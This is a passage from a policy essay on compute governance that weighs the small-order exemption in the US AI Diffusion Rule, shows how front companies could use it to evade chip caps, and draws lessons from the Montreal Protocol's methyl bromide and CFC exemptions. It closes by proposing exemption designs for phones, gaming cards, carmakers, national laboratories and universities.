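The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with many exceptions. It would have capped most countries outside a group of 18 close allies and partners at about 50,000 H100-equivalents each through 2027, not counting chips that went to specially approved companies.

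Small orders were exempt from both the licence and the national limit. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the exemption would cover the great majority of orders, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations with "clearly innocuous purposes". A government notice, *New BIS License Type C75*, described the exempt quantities as "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models".

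The exemption allowed each owner to receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of up to 26.9 million per calendar year, equal to 1,699 H100s. The seller had to ship directly to the owner, not through a distributor, and send officials a certificate in which the owner promised to stay within the limit. Owners located or headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo did not qualify.

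The AI company Anthropic supported the rule as a whole but thought this allowance too generous. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) pointed out that an order worth about $40 million could go ahead without review, and recommended a lower threshold to reduce smuggling. It also warned that Chinese firms were quickly setting up shell companies in third countries. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, so it had a commercial interest in stricter rules, but the objection is sound because a shell company can sign a certificate as easily as a university can. CNAS (2025) also wanted stronger action against smuggling but recommended that small quantities remain easy to buy.

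Other critics thought the rule was too strict. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that the allowance of 1,700 H100s would cover only 449 of Nvidia's GB300s, because each has a much higher total processing performance (TPP). But TPP doesn't measure how useful a chip is to every buyer, and most of the GB300's gain comes from 4-bit arithmetic. The 449 GB300s are worth about 1,000 H100s for training in 16-bit arithmetic, and only nine H100s to a laboratory that needs native FP64.

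The larger complaint was about the national limits. CSIS predicted bitter reactions in Poland and the Baltic states, allies left out of the favoured group, and argued that countries would resent being told they were "not allowed to try" to compete in AI.

In May 2025, after protests from industry and foreign partners, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster. It formally repealed the rule in November 2026. In the meantime, officials drafted another worldwide system. Capital Brief's *US drafts rules requiring American approval for all AI chip exports worldwide* describes a fairly simple review for up to 1,000 GB300s and possible site visits for larger clusters. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that officials withdrew this draft too. Because neither system was enforced,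 nobody knows how much either would have leaked.

### What if 1,000 institutions used the allowance?

The allowance was small for each buyer but large in total. If 1,000 institutions each bought 1,699 H100s a year, they would receive about 1.7 million chips without any official reviewing the orders. The table compares that total with figures from earlier sections.

| Compared with | H100-equivalents | 1,000 allowances as a multiple |
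|---|---|---|
| World output of AI chips in 2026 | 33 million | 0.05 |
| A yearly cap that replaces the world's chips evenly | 12 million | 0.14 |
| A yearly cap that replaces only worn-out chips | 1.3 million | 1.3 |
| Chips smuggled into China through 2025, Epoch AI's median estimate | 660,000 | 2.6 |
| The ten fastest public supercomputers | 165,000 | 10 |

Under the strictest cap, these exempt orders would exceed the total output the factories were allowed. National limits would be just as easy to exceed, since 30 institutions in one country could buy more in a year than that country's entire allocation through 2027.

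Most institutions would buy far less than the maximum, and most of the chips would stay with honest users, but a few institutions could cheat. A full allowance of 1,699 chips, running at 40 percent of peak speed, could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 17 days. Training a leading model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would take about 146,000 H100s, or the allowances of 86 institutions. Because the limit resets each calendar year, a front company could buy one full allowance in December and another in January.

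Two changes would make this kind of evasion much harder. If the allowance were cut to 16 H100-equivalents, the same training run would need more than 9,000 front companies instead of 86. Inspectors could also visit buyers at random. If 86 of the 1,000 institutions were fronts, visits to 50 institutions would have about a 99 percent chance of reaching at least one front.

Officials could also combine the purchases of institutions that share an owner or a computing network. Similarly, according to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule applies when Chinese companies get access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, at one data centre or across several linked ones. Combining purchases would catch careless cheats, but a government could still buy through 86 universities it controlled without formally linking them.

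### What the ozone treaty exempted

Methyl bromide is a gas that kills insects, weeds and fungi. Farmers injected it into soil before planting, and millers used it to clear pests from buildings. Under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries had to cut their use to 30 percent of the 1991 level by 2003 and stop in 2005, except for "critical uses". Governments applied for these exemptions for users who had no practical and affordable substitute and would face serious disruption without it. A technical committee examined the requests, and the treaty's members decided which to grant.

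The United States was the largest applicant. Its requests came mainly from growers of strawberries, tomatoes and peppers, along with flour mills and producers of dry-cured ham. In 2005 it received about 60 percent of the roughly 16,000 tonnes that the treaty's members approved for developed countries.

| Year | US critical-use exemption (tonnes) | Share of 1991 level |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 37% |
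| 2008 | 5,355 | 21% |
| 2011 | 2,055 | 8% |
| 2014 | 442 | 1.7% |
| 2016 | 235 | 0.9% |
| 2017 | 0 | 0% |

The methyl bromide exemption started badly. In the first year of the ban, American users were allowed more of the chemical than under the previous year's 30 percent limit, although some had to come from old stocks. US companies held stocks larger than a year's exemption. But the exempted amount then fell every year, probably because users had to reapply each time, show that they were looking for alternatives and face an outside review.

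The larger leak came through a separate exemption with no upper limit. Countries may use methyl bromide to kill pests in traded goods, such as timber and grain, before shipment or in quarantine. They have reported roughly 10,000 tonnes a year for this purpose, and by the 2010s this use far exceeded all critical uses.

Some use of methyl bromide never appeared in the reports. Measurements on the South Korean island of Jeju suggest that between 2008 and 2019 eastern China emitted about 2,900 tonnes a year more than official figures implied, plus or minus 1,300. The researchers thought the most likely cause was unreported or wrongly reported fumigation but could not say how much of it was illegal. There was also small-scale abuse, as in 2015, when a pest-control company used the gas at a holiday resort in the US Virgin Islands and poisoned a family of four, decades after the United States had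 banned its use in homes.

The comparison with methyl bromide favours a chip exemption that has a fixed total and expires each year. But chips are harder to control, because a farmer uses up the gas in a single treatment, whereas an accelerator that leaks this year can still train models four years later. Growers also needed less methyl bromide as substitutes improved, while scientists will probably want more computing power every year.

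### Why users would ask for more

A cap that made accelerators scarce would turn every exemption into a subsidy. If the right to make one H100-equivalent cost $10,000, an exemption for 1,699 of them would be worth $17 million a year, and 1,000 such exemptions would be worth $17 billion. Some holders would resell their chips. Others could profit without technically breaking the rules, for example by giving an AI company computing time in return for a donation.

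Companies would also lobby to widen the definition of a civilian user. An AI company that sells software to hospitals could describe its data centre as medical infrastructure. Industry groups already produce large estimates of the harm from chip policies. *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade association, estimates that such tariffs would cost the United States about $180 billion a year. The figure may be right, but it comes from an interested party, so treaty officials would need their own economists to check such claims.

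Governments could remove much of the profit from resale by making exempt users pay the full price, including the $10,000 for the right, and compensating them with larger grants. A university that received $17 million could still buy its 1,699 chips, but it would gain nothing by reselling them at the price it had paid. Removing the profit would not stop a government that wanted the chips for a secret project. Compensating users through grants would also shift some of the lobbying from treaty officials to the people who award grants.

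### When the rules are too strict

If hospitals and laboratories cannot get chips, people may turn against the whole agreement. The Diffusion Rule exempted most orders and was still withdrawn after protests from the countries and companies it restricted. A production cap would affect far more people, and newspapers could explain a cancelled hospital scan to readers much more easily than a hidden training run.

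The ozone treaty mostly avoided this with medicines. Its members allowed "essential uses" of CFCs, another group of banned chemicals, in asthma inhalers for about 20 years after developed countries had stopped most other uses. Patients did not have to go without an inhaler while manufacturers developed versions with different propellants, but the new versions cost them more because they were still under patent. In the United States, insured patients' average share of the cost of an albuterol inhaler rose from about $14 in 2004 to $25 after the government banned the CFC versions at the end of 2008.

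The treaty also lets a country use up to 20 tonnes of methyl bromide in an emergency if it notifies the treaty's secretariat, which is followed by a review. A chip agreement could similarly let a hospital replace up to four broken accelerators at once and report it within a week. If 20,000 hospitals each replaced four a year, they would use 80,000 chips annually, enough for 100,000 small research groups. Requiring hospitals to hand in the broken chips would keep the number in use the same and make false claims much harder.

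### Matching exemptions to users

An exemption by type of chip suits phones and PCs best. Buyers wouldn't need a licence, and manufacturers wouldn't have to build in a lock. Each device is so weak that it would be very hard to hide a pool of them large enough to matter. Officials would only have to review the exemption's limits as processors improved.

Gaming cards could have the same exemption if shops reported bulk purchases. A project that needed 1,800 RTX 5090s to reach 10^24 FLOP could buy them from a few dealers today. If shops had to report anyone who bought more than 20 a year, the project would need at least 90 buyers to avoid being reported. Internet cafés and animation studios would have to register, but a gamer buying one card would not be affected. Cards that manufacturers sell in servers should count against the cap.

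Carmakers could hold licences for driver-assistance processors, and inspectors could compare the number of processors each company bought with the number of cars it built. If a company bought a million processors, built 980,000 cars and kept 15,000 processors as spares, it would have to explain the other 5,000. If each were as powerful as Nvidia's Thor, those 5,000 would equal about 1,300 H100s in computing power. A simple lock that made each processor work only with its car's other electronics would discourage people from removing it later. Processors that a carmaker put in its own data centre should lose the exemption.

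National laboratories need a reserved quota for supercomputers because they buy thousands of accelerators at once. They also need the right to choose accelerators that perform well in double-precision (FP64) arithmetic. They should accept monitoring at their sites, which is affordable because there are so few of these machines. Weapons laboratories should have precision limits instead of full inspection.

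Universities would need different arrangements for a student with one accelerator and a campus with a thousand. Small groups could share a reserved quota under simple licences, with a limit of about 16 H100-equivalents for each campus and random visits to deter front organisations. Larger clusters should go into monitored centres that several universities share. University hospitals are harder to accommodate because of patient privacy. A technical lock would suit them well if engineers can make one that works. Until then, they could keep their records on site and accept slow outside connections and frequent counts of their chips.
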